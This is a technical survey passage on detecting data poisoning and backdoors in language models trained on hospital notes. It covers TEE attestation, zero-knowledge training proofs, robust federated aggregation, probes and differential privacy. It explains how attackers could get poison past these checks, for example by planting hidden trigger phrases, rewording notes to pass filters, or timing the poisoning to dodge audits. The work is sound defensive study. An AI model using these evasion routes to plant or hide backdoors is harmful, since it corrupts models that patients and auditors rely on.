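The hospital starts by committing to its dataset, which means publishing a hash that fixes the contents without revealing them. The usual construction is a Merkle tree. The hospital hashes every note, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four notes with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

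$$r = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

Changing one word in one note changes the root of the hash tree. The hospital can later prove that a note belongs to the dataset by revealing the hashes next to the note's path up the tree, at most 13 for 5,000 notes. The hospital needs to attach a random string to each note before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short note and check the guess against its hash.

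The whole procedure then looks like this:

1. The hospital gives the root to the auditor, or to a neutral party that records the date.
2. The hospital and the auditor agree on a checking program. Both read its code and record its hash.
3. A TEE loads the program and the decrypted notes, computes the root again, and stops if it differs from the recorded one.
4. The program checks the notes. Only the result leaves the TEE, with a signature that covers the result, the root and the program's hash.
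5. The training program, also in a TEE, hashes the notes it trains on. A second signed statement lists the hashes of the notes, the reference model, the training settings and the finished weights.
6. The auditor hashes the model that the developer wants to release and compares all the values.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the two sides of an AI treaty can agree on code more easily than on a human inspector, because an inspector remembers what they see, while both sides can examine a program byte by byte for anything it stores or sends. It describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic that used mutually inspected code.

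Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built most of this chain for language models, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. Their system issues a signed statement for each operation:

| Operation | Hashes in the signed statement |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Original dataset, processed dataset |
| Fine-tuning | Processed dataset, starting model, settings, finished weights |
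| Evaluation | Finished weights, test data, score |

Each statement shares a hash with the next, so an auditor can follow the data from the original collection to the released model. The system can also sign statistics about a dataset, such as word frequencies. A developer can add a new kind of check by writing another script. A count of drug names for each hospital, for example, would be easy to add.

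Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, outside the TEE's protection, so someone who controls the machine could supply clean notes during the check and poisoned ones during training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when it is used. Training programs read records in random order, so the system multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. If three notes hash to 5, 7 and 3, the product is 105, or 6 modulo 11. If someone swaps the last note for one that hashes to 4, the product is 140, or 8 modulo 11. The system also includes each record's position number in its hash, so the final value changes if the disk returns a different record from the one requested.

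### What passing a filter means

Suppose the checking program catches 99 percent of openly harmful documents, and an attacker has placed 250 of them among a million. On average, 2.5 get through. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor. To get 250 past the program, the attacker would have to place 25,000.

Now suppose each of the 250 documents, read alone, is indistinguishable from an ordinary, harmless note, such as a treatment plan that names an approved painkiller. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary notes, it will also flag two or three of these documents and let the rest through. The attacker can make up for the loss by planting three more.

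The TEE would sign the result in both cases, and both signatures would be valid. They show that this filter ran on this data and flagged a certain number of documents, but not that the remaining documents are harmless.

Developers also can't reliably tell from the number of flagged documents whether the filter has caught any harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it flags about 10,000 harmless documents in a million. Catching the openly harmful ones as well would raise the total to about 10,245, but so would a false positive rate of about 1.025 percent. Developers would normally read the flagged documents to find out which had happened. If nobody can read them, the only options are to discard them all, including the 10,000 harmless ones, or keep them all.

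The hospital's own doctors may read the notes, so the program could send them any it flags and include their verdicts in the result. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies the cryptographic version of this problem, in which someone must prove a result that depends on an outside judge without revealing the private data. It shows that no method can do this for every such computation, but that it is possible if the judge signs each answer. The signatures would show who cleared a note, but not whether that doctor was honest.

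Programs that compare documents with one another can find more than a filter that scores each document separately. For example, a program could list every phrase that appears in at least 100 notes and nearly always with the same drug. It would find "seen at the morning clinic", and the 100-note threshold would make the released list unlikely to expose any single patient. The auditor could then try the phrase on the finished model, which the hidden data had made difficult. The program would miss a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a style of writing, and it would find nothing in the number lists used for subliminal learning.

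A more ambitious option is to run an AI auditing agent, like the one in Egler and colleagues' experiment, inside the TEE and release only a report of what it flags as suspicious. This is technically plausible because PAL\*M has run models with 8 billion parameters in a TEE, but the PAL\*M tests did not include such an agent. The hospitals would also have to trust that the report contained no patient details.

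Confidential computing has an advantage over federated learning in testing for some backdoors. Some, like Clarke and colleagues' German-language backdoor, appear only when poisoned and clean data are mixed, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) that decrypts all the hospitals' notes could test the mixture.

### Proofs about the training run

Checking the data does little good if the developer can secretly train on something else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that addresses this problem without special hardware. The software runs alongside the training program and keeps a signed record of every step, including a hash of the batch and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. It makes the fingerprints by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, thin matrix and hashing the product. It also reruns randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded batch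 produces the recorded weights.

If the software repeats each step with probability $p$, and $k$ steps used undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If 1 percent of steps are repeated, 250 undeclared documents in 250 different steps give a 92 percent chance of detection. In tests with undeclared data spread evenly over the run, Liu and Sharma detected amounts large enough for poisoning almost every time. But by the same calculation, an attacker who put all the documents into five steps would have only a 5 percent chance of being detected. An auditor worried about this could ask for more steps to be repeated.

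The record also lets an auditor check whether a given text was used in training. This helps with known poisons, such as a document that has caused trouble elsewhere, but the auditor must have the text. Hospitals would probably want to restrict these queries, because someone could use them to test guesses about a patient.

None of this exposes hospital A's invented notes, because they are part of the declared data. The design also depends on a signing program that runs on the developer's own machine. The program's code is scrambled to make it hard to understand, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy its behaviour or alter it unnoticed.

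Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs, and they need neither special hardware nor secret software. The prover rewrites the computation as equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime, commits to every intermediate value, and answers random challenges. Most of a training step is matrix multiplication, and the method reduces verifying an entire matrix product to a check at a random point. With a prime of about 254 bits, a false product has almost no chance of passing.

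Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved single LoRA steps this way for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step used one training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove and less than four to check. At that speed, proving one pass over hospital A's 5,000 notes would take one to two weeks on a single graphics chip, not counting the time for commitments.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to the data. Before training, the developer commits to the examples and to a manifest that lists sources, licences, preprocessing and training settings, and a notary can record both. For each training step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared rules. The developer then combines these proofs into one, which takes under 200 milliseconds to check.

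The manifest can also set quotas, which offer some protection against poisoning. A quota could cap hospital A's share of the examples in each pass through the data without the auditor learning which examples the developer used. But the hospital could still fill its quota with invented notes, and a few hundred may be enough to poison the model.

Another gap in such proofs is that they cover a version of the training in whole-number arithmetic, while graphics chips use floating-point numbers and round differently. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point this out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* and propose a design for the initial training of large models that would cover floating-point arithmetic and slow training by an estimated 2 to 10 percent. They expect a deployable prototype to take about three years.

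Proving a property of the trained model takes less computation than proving how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed training objective on inputs the auditor chooses. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, regardless of how long training lasted. But a model with a backdoor can do just as well on inputs without the trigger.

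Outsiders also can't tell from the weights whether a developer applied differential privacy. The noise it adds makes the model worse, so developers have a reason to leave some of it out. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor keeps the weights and adds the noise. Ordinary graphics chips compute the gradients and cap each example's contribution, and the TEE checks a random sample of their work by recomputing it.

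This check catches frequent cheating but may miss a few dishonest steps. Ge and colleagues set their threshold at 50 dishonest steps, because attacks with fewer brought little or no gain in quality and no measurable extra leak of private data. They assumed a developer would cheat to get a better model. They did not test how many steps someone would need to plant a behaviour, so the threshold shouldn't reassure an auditor looking for backdoors. Even a perfect certificate would show only that the training program limited each contribution, not what the contributors put in.

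### Testing the model inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same procedure to the finished model. The developer uploads the encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor uploads encrypted test questions and scoring code. The TEE runs the test and records the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model, the code and the questions. Neither side sees the other's material, so the developer cannot train the model on the questions.

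When a user later prompts the model, again in a TEE, the answer comes with evidence that the published score is for the same weights. This prevents a developer from submitting a harmless model for the audit and releasing a different one. *ZKPROV* (2025) presents a method for proving cryptographically that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset, and demonstrates it with medical questions.

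Attestable Audits works whether the training used federated learning, confidential computing or a closed collection, because it needs no training data. But the score covers only the questions in the test. A model that favours the painkiller after the phrase "seen at the morning clinic" would pass unless a question included that phrase.

The prototype's 8-billion-parameter model also had to be compressed to fit into the TEE. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was 51.4 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model outside the TEE. An auditor should make sure that the released model is the version that was tested, since compression can change behaviour as well as accuracy.

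### What the checks cost

None of these designs shows that the training data is harmless. The table lists what each one does show, what else it leaves open, and its measured cost.

| Design | What it shows | Other gaps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Which data, settings and starting model produced the weights | Hardware flaws; training across several machines | About 2% of fine-tuning time at most; up to 11% of evaluation time; 38–43% for operations on data kept on disk |
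| Liu and Sharma | Which recorded batches produced the weights | Undeclared data in very few steps | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory, at 2 billion parameters |
| Liao and colleagues | That each LoRA step was correct | Rounding on real chips | 122–249 seconds per one-example step, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | That each step used committed data within the quotas | Rounding on real chips | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
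| Ge and colleagues | That training applied the declared privacy limits | A few dishonest steps | 4.4–14.9% extra time |
| Schnabl and colleagues | That this model earned this score | Behaviour outside the test | About 48 times the price of ordinary GPU use |

The figures come from different models and machines, so they are only a rough guide. The percentages for PAL\*M are shares of the total time, and they leave out the overhead of the TEE itself because the comparison runs also took place inside one. Hashing data on disk made jobs take 60 to 74 percent longer, but a hospital has to hash each dataset only once and could avoid nearly all of the extra time by loading the data into protected memory.

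Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. They also note that Akgül and colleagues report lower times but not the size of their model, so it is unclear whether the lower times come from a better method or a smaller model.

In Schnabl and colleagues' price list, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on a processor with a TEE and $0.12 on a GPU, or about 48 times as much with the TEE. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that matches their price for an ordinary processor without a TEE. They expect a version on GPUs with TEEs to cost as little as five times the ordinary price, and PAL\*M's later results suggest that the signing itself adds little.

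For a hospital project, hardware attestation is therefore affordable now. Zero-knowledge proofs of every training step are practical only for short fine-tuning runs.

### Where the chain can fail

Whoever writes the filter decides what counts as suspicious. A hospital that writes its own filter can write one that its data will pass. If the auditor writes it, the hospital will want to read the code before running it on patient notes. A dishonest employee may read the code too, and can then reword invented notes until they pass.

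Honest hospitals also want to pass, because they could lose their place in the project if they fail. A hospital could run the filter privately, delete the notes it flags, and commit to the rest. It would then get a clean certificate without anyone asking how the deleted notes got into the records.

It helps if the hospital has to commit to its data before it knows what the check will be. In Allen and colleagues' ZkAudit design, the developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and auditors can later request the result of any function they choose. Google's keyboard system requires a list of permitted programs before the upload, but an auditor could propose a general program, such as one that counts the notes containing a phrase, and supply the phrase later.

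The auditor could also keep the code secret and let only a yes or no leave the TEE. Even a malicious program's result could then reveal only one bit per run. The hospital would have to limit the number of runs, but TEEs don't reliably keep count of them. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) explains that an operator can restore an older saved state, which would reset a counter. In the paper's system for federated learning, randomly chosen clients check the server's state in every round.

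A commitment also does not reveal tampering that happened before it was made. If the employee adds the notes in March and the hospital commits in June, the root includes them. The record system could sign each note when a doctor saves it, so that the checking program could reject unsigned notes, but an employee with a doctor's login could still add signed ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise a similar problem for developers, who could invent a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never took place. They want independent evidence that the run happened, such as data from a device that records traffic between the machines in the cluster.

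Every TEE-based design depends on the security of the hardware. Someone who breaks a TEE's protection may be able to sign false results for the data check, the training run and the model test. Schnabl and colleagues mention several known kinds of flaw, including signals that leak secrets, interference from the host machine and manipulation of memory addresses. Attestations identify the software and firmware in use, so auditors can reject versions with known flaws.

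Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks and side-channel leaks out of their security analysis. This omission matters most if hospital A runs the TEE in its own building, where the dishonest employee might be able to get to the machine. Having a third party host the machine would be safer.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on TEEs from several manufacturers. Suppose each type has an independent 5 percent chance of being broken. With three types, an attacker who needs to forge all three results has only about a 0.01 percent chance of succeeding. But the chance that at least one type leaks the patient notes rises from 5 to 14 percent, so hospitals may well refuse the arrangement.

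### Attestation or checks of the model

The best argument for attestation is that a program can go through every document, however large the collection, and do part of the work human readers would have done. Commitments also preserve evidence. If the model misbehaves a year later and a court orders hospital A to produce its notes, investigators can verify that these are the notes the developer trained on.

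The main argument against relying on a fixed filter is that it finds only what its author thought of. Tests of the model check for bad behaviour directly, whether it came from poisoned notes, a dishonest developer or an accident. People may also take a valid signature as a sign that the data is safe and test the model less.

In the experiment by Egler and colleagues, the agent caught more harmful models with the dataset alone than with a standard benchmark alone, and more still with both. An attested filter would probably catch far fewer than the agent did with the dataset, because the agent could follow up anything odd in the data and the researchers had chosen attacks that get past content filters.

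An auditor who can get only one program approved should ask for one that reports unusual phrases and patterns to try on the model, rather than one that returns pass or fail.

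## Screening contributions during federated training

In federated learning, the patient notes stay on the hospitals' own machines. Unless every hospital runs attested hardware, no approved program can inspect the notes, and the server coordinating the training has only the updates that the hospitals send back each round. The server can measure an update's size, compare it with the others, test the model with and without it, or run a classifier over its numbers. Whether these checks expose invented notes depends on how an update trained on invented notes differs from one trained on real ones.

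### Replacing the average

With plain averaging, a single client can set the result to any value. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for every rule that sums the updates with fixed weights. Suppose five hospitals of equal size train a model together, and hospitals B to E send changes of 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.15 for one parameter. If hospital A knows these values and wants the average to be 1, it sends $5 \times 1 - 0.44 = 4.56$.

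Researchers call a client that may send anything "Byzantine", and they have designed rules for combining updates that are harder for such a client to manipulate. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two of them. For each parameter, the median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

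Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one whole update. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are dishonest, the server gives client $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the client's update and $N(i)$ stands for the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

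With five hospitals and $f = 1$, each update's score sums the squared distances to its two nearest updates. Hospital C's update of 0.10 has the lowest score, $0.01^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.0005$, while hospital A's update of 4.56 scores about 39. The table shows what each rule returns for this crude attack and for a subtler one in which hospital A sends 0.14. The average of the four honest values is 0.11.

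| Rule | Hospital A sends 4.56 | Hospital A sends 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean (one value off each end) | 0.12 | 0.117 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Krum scores each update only against its nearest neighbours because dishonest clients can work together. If the score covered all the other updates, one client could send a huge update to pull the centre of the group away, and a partner could submit that centre as its own update and have it selected.

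The proof for Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, so it takes at least five hospitals to tolerate one dishonest member. This guarantee would not cover either of the US cancer projects described earlier, which each involve four centres.

All three rules rely on bad updates being outliers. They deal well with 4.56, but 0.14 lies between two honest values, so it does not stand out. An employee who plants invented notes and lets the hospital's software train normally would probably produce updates like 0.14.

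An honest participant can also send an outlier. If hospital A were a children's hospital that truthfully sent 0.60, the three rules would return 0.11, 0.12 and 0.10, the same values they returned for 4.56. The children's records would have almost no effect on that parameter.

Blanchard and colleagues assume all honest clients draw their data from the same source, which is rarely true of hospitals. *ProDiGy* (2025) warns that differences between clients make malicious updates increasingly hard to tell from honest ones. *LEAN* (2026), a method for clients with poor connections and varied data, avoids the problem by assuming all clients are honest.

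Newer methods reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes nearest neighbour mixing, which processes the updates before the server applies a standard rule. This makes most such rules perform as well as any rule can on varied data, though that may still be poor. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), two more recent families of rules, centered clipping and Huber aggregators, are mathematically equivalent, and both can fail when the clients' data differs a lot and many clients are dishonest.

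There is also a limit that no rule can beat. For a simple class of loss functions, Yin and colleagues show that the error in the trained parameters is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the dishonest share of the clients, $m$ the number of clients, and $n$ now the number of examples each client holds. The left-hand term is the room that dishonest clients have to hide in. Honest updates based on more data lie closer together, so going from 100 to 10,000 notes per hospital cuts this room to a tenth. Adding more hospitals doesn't shrink it if the dishonest share stays the same. And the formula again assumes that all the honest data comes from one source.

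For large models, the median and trimmed mean can do far worse than this. They treat each parameter separately, so an attacker can make a small, unremarkable change to every one, and the changes add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that in bad cases their error is larger than that of the best rules by a factor of the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 362 for a LoRA adapter with 131,072 parameters.

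### Clients that train on unsafe examples

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, were the first to test such rules against an attack on a language model's safety. Ten clients, each with 500 examples, fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 using LoRA. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds. Seven clients trained on ordinary conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, both public collections. The other three trained on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, taken from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or written by another language model. These malicious clients attacked only through their data and otherwise followed the training procedure exactly.

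The researchers then gave the finished model harmful requests, and a judge model rated each answer as safe or unsafe. They repeated the experiment with the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and three other published defences. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Honest data / harmful data | No attack | Attack, plain averaging | Attack, best of six defences | Attack, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
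| LMSYS-Chat / BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 84.2 |
| WildChat / BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 82.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat / model-written | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 83.1 |
| WildChat / model-written | 43.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 72.5 |

In their summary, Ye and colleagues report that safety fell by up to 70 percent, the six defences recovered at most 4 percentage points, and the repair recovered up to 69. Some of the detailed results in the table go slightly beyond these figures. On a cruder score based only on the wording of a refusal, a defence called DnC recovered 15 points in one case, but the defences still left most of the damage in place. Runs with 50 and 100 clients, again with 30 percent malicious, gave similar results.

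Their explanation is that both kinds of data train the model to do nearly the same thing, answer the request directly and in detail, and differ only in what is being requested. When the researchers compared the clients' updates pair by pair, the malicious ones didn't form a separate group, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

The server repairs the model after federated training, without identifying who was malicious. It first uses a language model to write harmful and ordinary requests. It then collects answers to both, adding a safety reminder to the harmful requests so that the model refuses them. Finally, it fine-tunes the trained model on 1,000 of these examples for 500 steps. The figures in the table are for examples written by an outside model. The score in the first row was 84.2 with those examples, 72.9 when the trained model wrote its own, and 44.2 with examples from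 an existing dataset. Helpfulness hardly changed in most cases.

In every row, the repaired model is safer than the model that was never attacked. This suggests that the repair adds safety training on top of what the malicious clients taught and doesn't undo it. That is good enough if the model has stopped refusing, because the developer knows which behaviour is missing and can write examples of it. It wouldn't help against an unnoticed preference for one painkiller. Developers should keep a copy of the model from before the repair, since the extra training may hide signs that an auditor could have used.

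### A probe that has seen bad updates

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) used the same attack and datasets but reached a different conclusion about the updates. They trained a probe, here a very simple classifier, to tell malicious LoRA updates from honest ones.

The researchers take the change in the $B$ matrices (one half of each LoRA adapter) in the model's first layer since the start of local training, string all the numbers together into one long vector $x$, and divide it by its length to get $\tilde{x} = x / \lVert x \rVert$. The probe then computes

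$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which multiplies each number in $\tilde{x}$ by a learned weight in $a$, adds the products and a constant $c$, and turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. An update counts as malicious if $s$ is at least 0.8. Because of the division, only the direction of the update matters, and an attacker gains nothing by sending a smaller one.

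To find $a$ and $c$, the researchers simulated honest and malicious clients before the real training began, so they knew which update came from which. They tried the probe in three ways:

- on the final update each client sends
- on every step of the client's local training
- on a second adapter that each client trains alongside the real one, always from the same starting point, and that serves only for the check

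The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. In the version with the second adapter, a client's weight is $(1-\rho)^7$, where $\rho$ is the share of its steps that the probe flags. If the probe flags half of the steps, the weight falls below 0.01.

The table shows the percentage of safe answers for two models, with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the harmful data.

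| | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| 30% malicious, plain averaging | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 | 43.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 59.0 |
| DnC | 16.9 | 67.1 |
| Probe, final update | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| Probe, every step | 76.4 | 58.5 |
| Probe, second adapter | 77.1 | 96.9 |

On Llama, the best probe recovered all of the loss, while Multi-Krum recovered less than 6 points. On Qwen, Multi-Krum and DnC recovered part of the loss and the trimmed mean recovered none. Two of the three probes did worse than Multi-Krum with this pair of datasets but better with the other three pairs.

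The version with the second adapter depends on the hospitals' cooperation. A dishonest hospital could train the real adapter on poisoned notes and the second one on clean notes. Attested hardware at each hospital would prevent this, but a program running on that hardware could then check the notes directly, without a second adapter.

The probe on the final update is harder to fool in this way, because the server receives that update anyway. But the probe becomes less accurate over the rounds, because honest updates change as the shared model changes. Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's weight after round 20 of 100. A hospital that behaved well for 20 rounds could then switch to poisoned notes and keep its full weight.

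False alarms also matter when the clients are hospitals, because they could damage a hospital's reputation. When 20 percent of clients were malicious, about a third of the training steps the probe flagged came from honest clients. The version with the second adapter had almost no false alarms.

### How the updates can be both alike and different

Ye and colleagues found the malicious updates indistinguishable, while Tao and colleagues could separate them almost perfectly. Both results can be right because the methods use different information. Krum and similar rules have no examples to learn from, so they can only measure how far apart two updates are overall, and nearly all of that distance comes from ordinary differences between clients.

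In a simple example, each client's update contains 10,000 numbers that vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and malicious training adds 5 to only one of them. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 20,000, give or take 283. Between an honest and a malicious update it is about 20,025, a difference too small to notice against that variation. But someone with enough labelled examples can learn which number to check. If they flag every update in which it exceeds 2.5, they will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

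The probe's advantage therefore depends on having the right training examples. Tao and colleagues trained it on other samples from the same datasets that their malicious clients used, so the experiment doesn't show how well it detects an unfamiliar attack. It might do worse, since the lie-detecting probes of Goyal and colleagues did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. The probe also has to start from the same random LoRA values as the clients, and it may not work on a different model without retraining.

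Both papers test only whether the model refuses openly harmful requests, not whether it has a hidden loyalty, such as a preference for one company's painkiller. Such a preference would probably leave a fainter trace in the updates. The malicious clients in these experiments held only harmful examples, whereas hospital A might hold 500 invented notes and 4,500 real ones, so most of its update would come from the real ones.

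An auditor could try to build a probe for this case by writing artificial patient notes, simulating several hundred hospitals, and giving some of them a planted preference for a randomly chosen drug, with or without a trigger phrase. If the probe still worked on drugs left out of its training, the auditor would have some reason to trust it with a drug that nobody suspects. The published experiments have not tested this, and artificial notes may differ too much from real ones.

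If the hospital is honest and only an employee is dishonest, the hospital can help screen its own data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a defence in which honest clients look for poisoned examples in their own datasets. They share some information through the server because one client's data may not be enough to recognise the poison.

### What secure aggregation takes away

All of these checks need the individual updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only their sum. Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, point out that a server can compute an average from the sum but not a median or a trimmed mean. It also can't compute Krum's distances or run a probe on each client. In the example with five hospitals, the server would receive only the total, 5.00. That total might suggest a problem, but any of the five hospitals could be responsible. If hospital A sends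 0.14, the total is an unremarkable 0.58.

Assumpcao and Villas suggest judging the model after each round instead. A sample of clients test it on their own data and report the loss. If the average loss rises by more than 25 percent, the server restores the last good version and lowers the reputation of everyone who took part in that round, so it is less likely to pick them again. Honest clients recover their reputation in later rounds, but an attacker keeps losing it because the rounds it joins keep going badly. This worked in a small test with 12 clients, one of which sent random noise. The method would miss a backdoor, since a backdoor doesn't make the model worse on ordinary data. Dishonest clients can also report false losses.

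Other designs give up some privacy or some speed in order to screen individual clients.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses group testing, a method that laboratories use to find a few infected people with a small number of pooled tests. The server puts the clients into overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each group, so it learns only the sum of each group's contributions. For example, nine hospitals could be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with one group for each row and each column. If the sums for the second row and the third column both look bad, the hospital where they cross is the likely culprit. If two hospitals in different rows and columns are dishonest, two rows and two columns look bad, and the two honest hospitals where they also cross come under suspicion.

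Xhemrishi and colleagues put 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four. The server can't combine the groups' sums to find the total for fewer than four clients, so clients get as much privacy as they would from secure aggregation among four clients instead of 15. In one test, five clients labelled pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the model mistook 38.4 percent of horses for deer. Group testing reduced this to 5.3 percent, but also lowered overall accuracy from 78.1 to 76.5 percent.

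A test on skin lesion images is closer to the hospital example. Malicious clients labelled melanomas as harmless moles, and the data differed considerably between clients. Group testing reduced the share of melanomas that the model classified as moles from 38.7 to 17.7 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 60.3 to 54.9 percent, partly because the method excluded honest clients with unusual data.

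The server judged each group by testing the group's combined model on 100 of the server's own images and measuring how often it recognised the label under attack. For a language model, the server would need test questions that bring out the planted behaviour. If the behaviour appears only after the phrase "seen at the morning clinic", every group will pass a test that omits the phrase.

**Similarity under encryption.** Some cryptographic methods let a server compute with values it can't read. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) describes one such system, PEAR, which measures the similarity of encrypted updates and weights them accordingly. Other systems split each update into secret shares to carry out Krum-like selection. Depending on the design, the server may learn the distances between updates, and Xhemrishi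 and colleagues note that it's unclear whether these distances reveal anything more.

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) why such systems are slow. A normal program sorts numbers by comparing two of them and acting on the result. Under encryption, the program must not reveal the result, so it has to do the work for every possible result. Even a single comparison takes a fair amount of computation, and a median needs many comparisons for each parameter. An encrypted rule also can't work better than the unencrypted one, and these rules failed against Ye and colleagues' attack. The probe might suit encryption better, since most of its computation is one weighted sum per client, but Tao and colleagues did not try this.

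A client can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update obeys a rule, such as a size limit. In the example, a limit of 0.20 would prevent hospital A from sending 4.56 and keep the average between 0.048 and 0.128, but hospital A could still send 0.14.

Lesaignoux and colleagues instead use proofs to show outsiders that the server screened updates correctly. The server sees every update and removes those that point in an unusual direction. The proofs don't reveal the updates or which clients the server rejected, which also makes it harder for attackers to learn how close to the threshold they can go. An auditor who arrives months later could use the proofs as evidence that the screening took place. However, clients have to trust the server with their updates, so the design isn't an alternative to secure aggregation.

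| Design | What the server learns | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | One sum per round | Nearly everything |
| Group testing | Sums of small groups | Behaviour that the server's own test doesn't bring out |
| Similarity under encryption | Weights or distances, depending on the design | Updates that look like the honest ones |
| Proof of limited size | That each update is within the limit | Poisoned updates of normal size |
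| Screening inside a TEE | Only what the approved program releases | Whatever the program itself misses |

The last row describes the most promising option for an auditor. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), a program can compute medians or Krum scores from the individual updates, or run a probe on each one, without anyone seeing them and at close to normal speed. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention one such system, SEAR. However, everyone has to trust the hardware, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

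### Limiting what a client can do

Differential privacy works without spotting anyone. It limits how much a contributor can change the model, whatever they send, so it needs neither outliers nor labelled examples. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, work out how much protection this gives against poisoning. If $k$ clients conspire, then for any set $S$ of possible models

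$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D) \in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

where $M$ is the training procedure, $D$ the data with those clients behaving honestly, and $D'$ the data with them poisoning. The term with $\delta$ is normally tiny. The probabilities come from the random noise that the procedure adds.

Let $S$ be the set of models that recommend the painkiller in more than half of treatment plans, and suppose that honest training would produce such a model once in 1,000 runs. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one dishonest client can multiply this chance by at most $e^1 \approx 2.7$, to 2.7 in 1,000. Three clients working together can raise it to at most about 20 in 1,000. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a single client could multiply it by up to $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$, which puts the upper bound above 1, so the formula no longer limits the chance.

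At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee no longer prevents a client from doing this much damage, though a client may not be able to do it in practice. But Xie and colleagues found that when few clients were malicious or the attack was strong, the damage came close to what their limits allowed.

They also calculate how many dishonest clients a single prediction can withstand. Suppose that, averaged over the random noise, a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the next best one 0.1. Ignoring $\delta$, the top answer is certain to stay the same as long as the number of dishonest clients is below

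$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx \frac{1.1}{\varepsilon}$$

That allows one dishonest client at $\varepsilon = 1$, ten at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and none at $\varepsilon = 8$. In practice, a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, so beyond a certain point more privacy gives less protection against dishonest clients.

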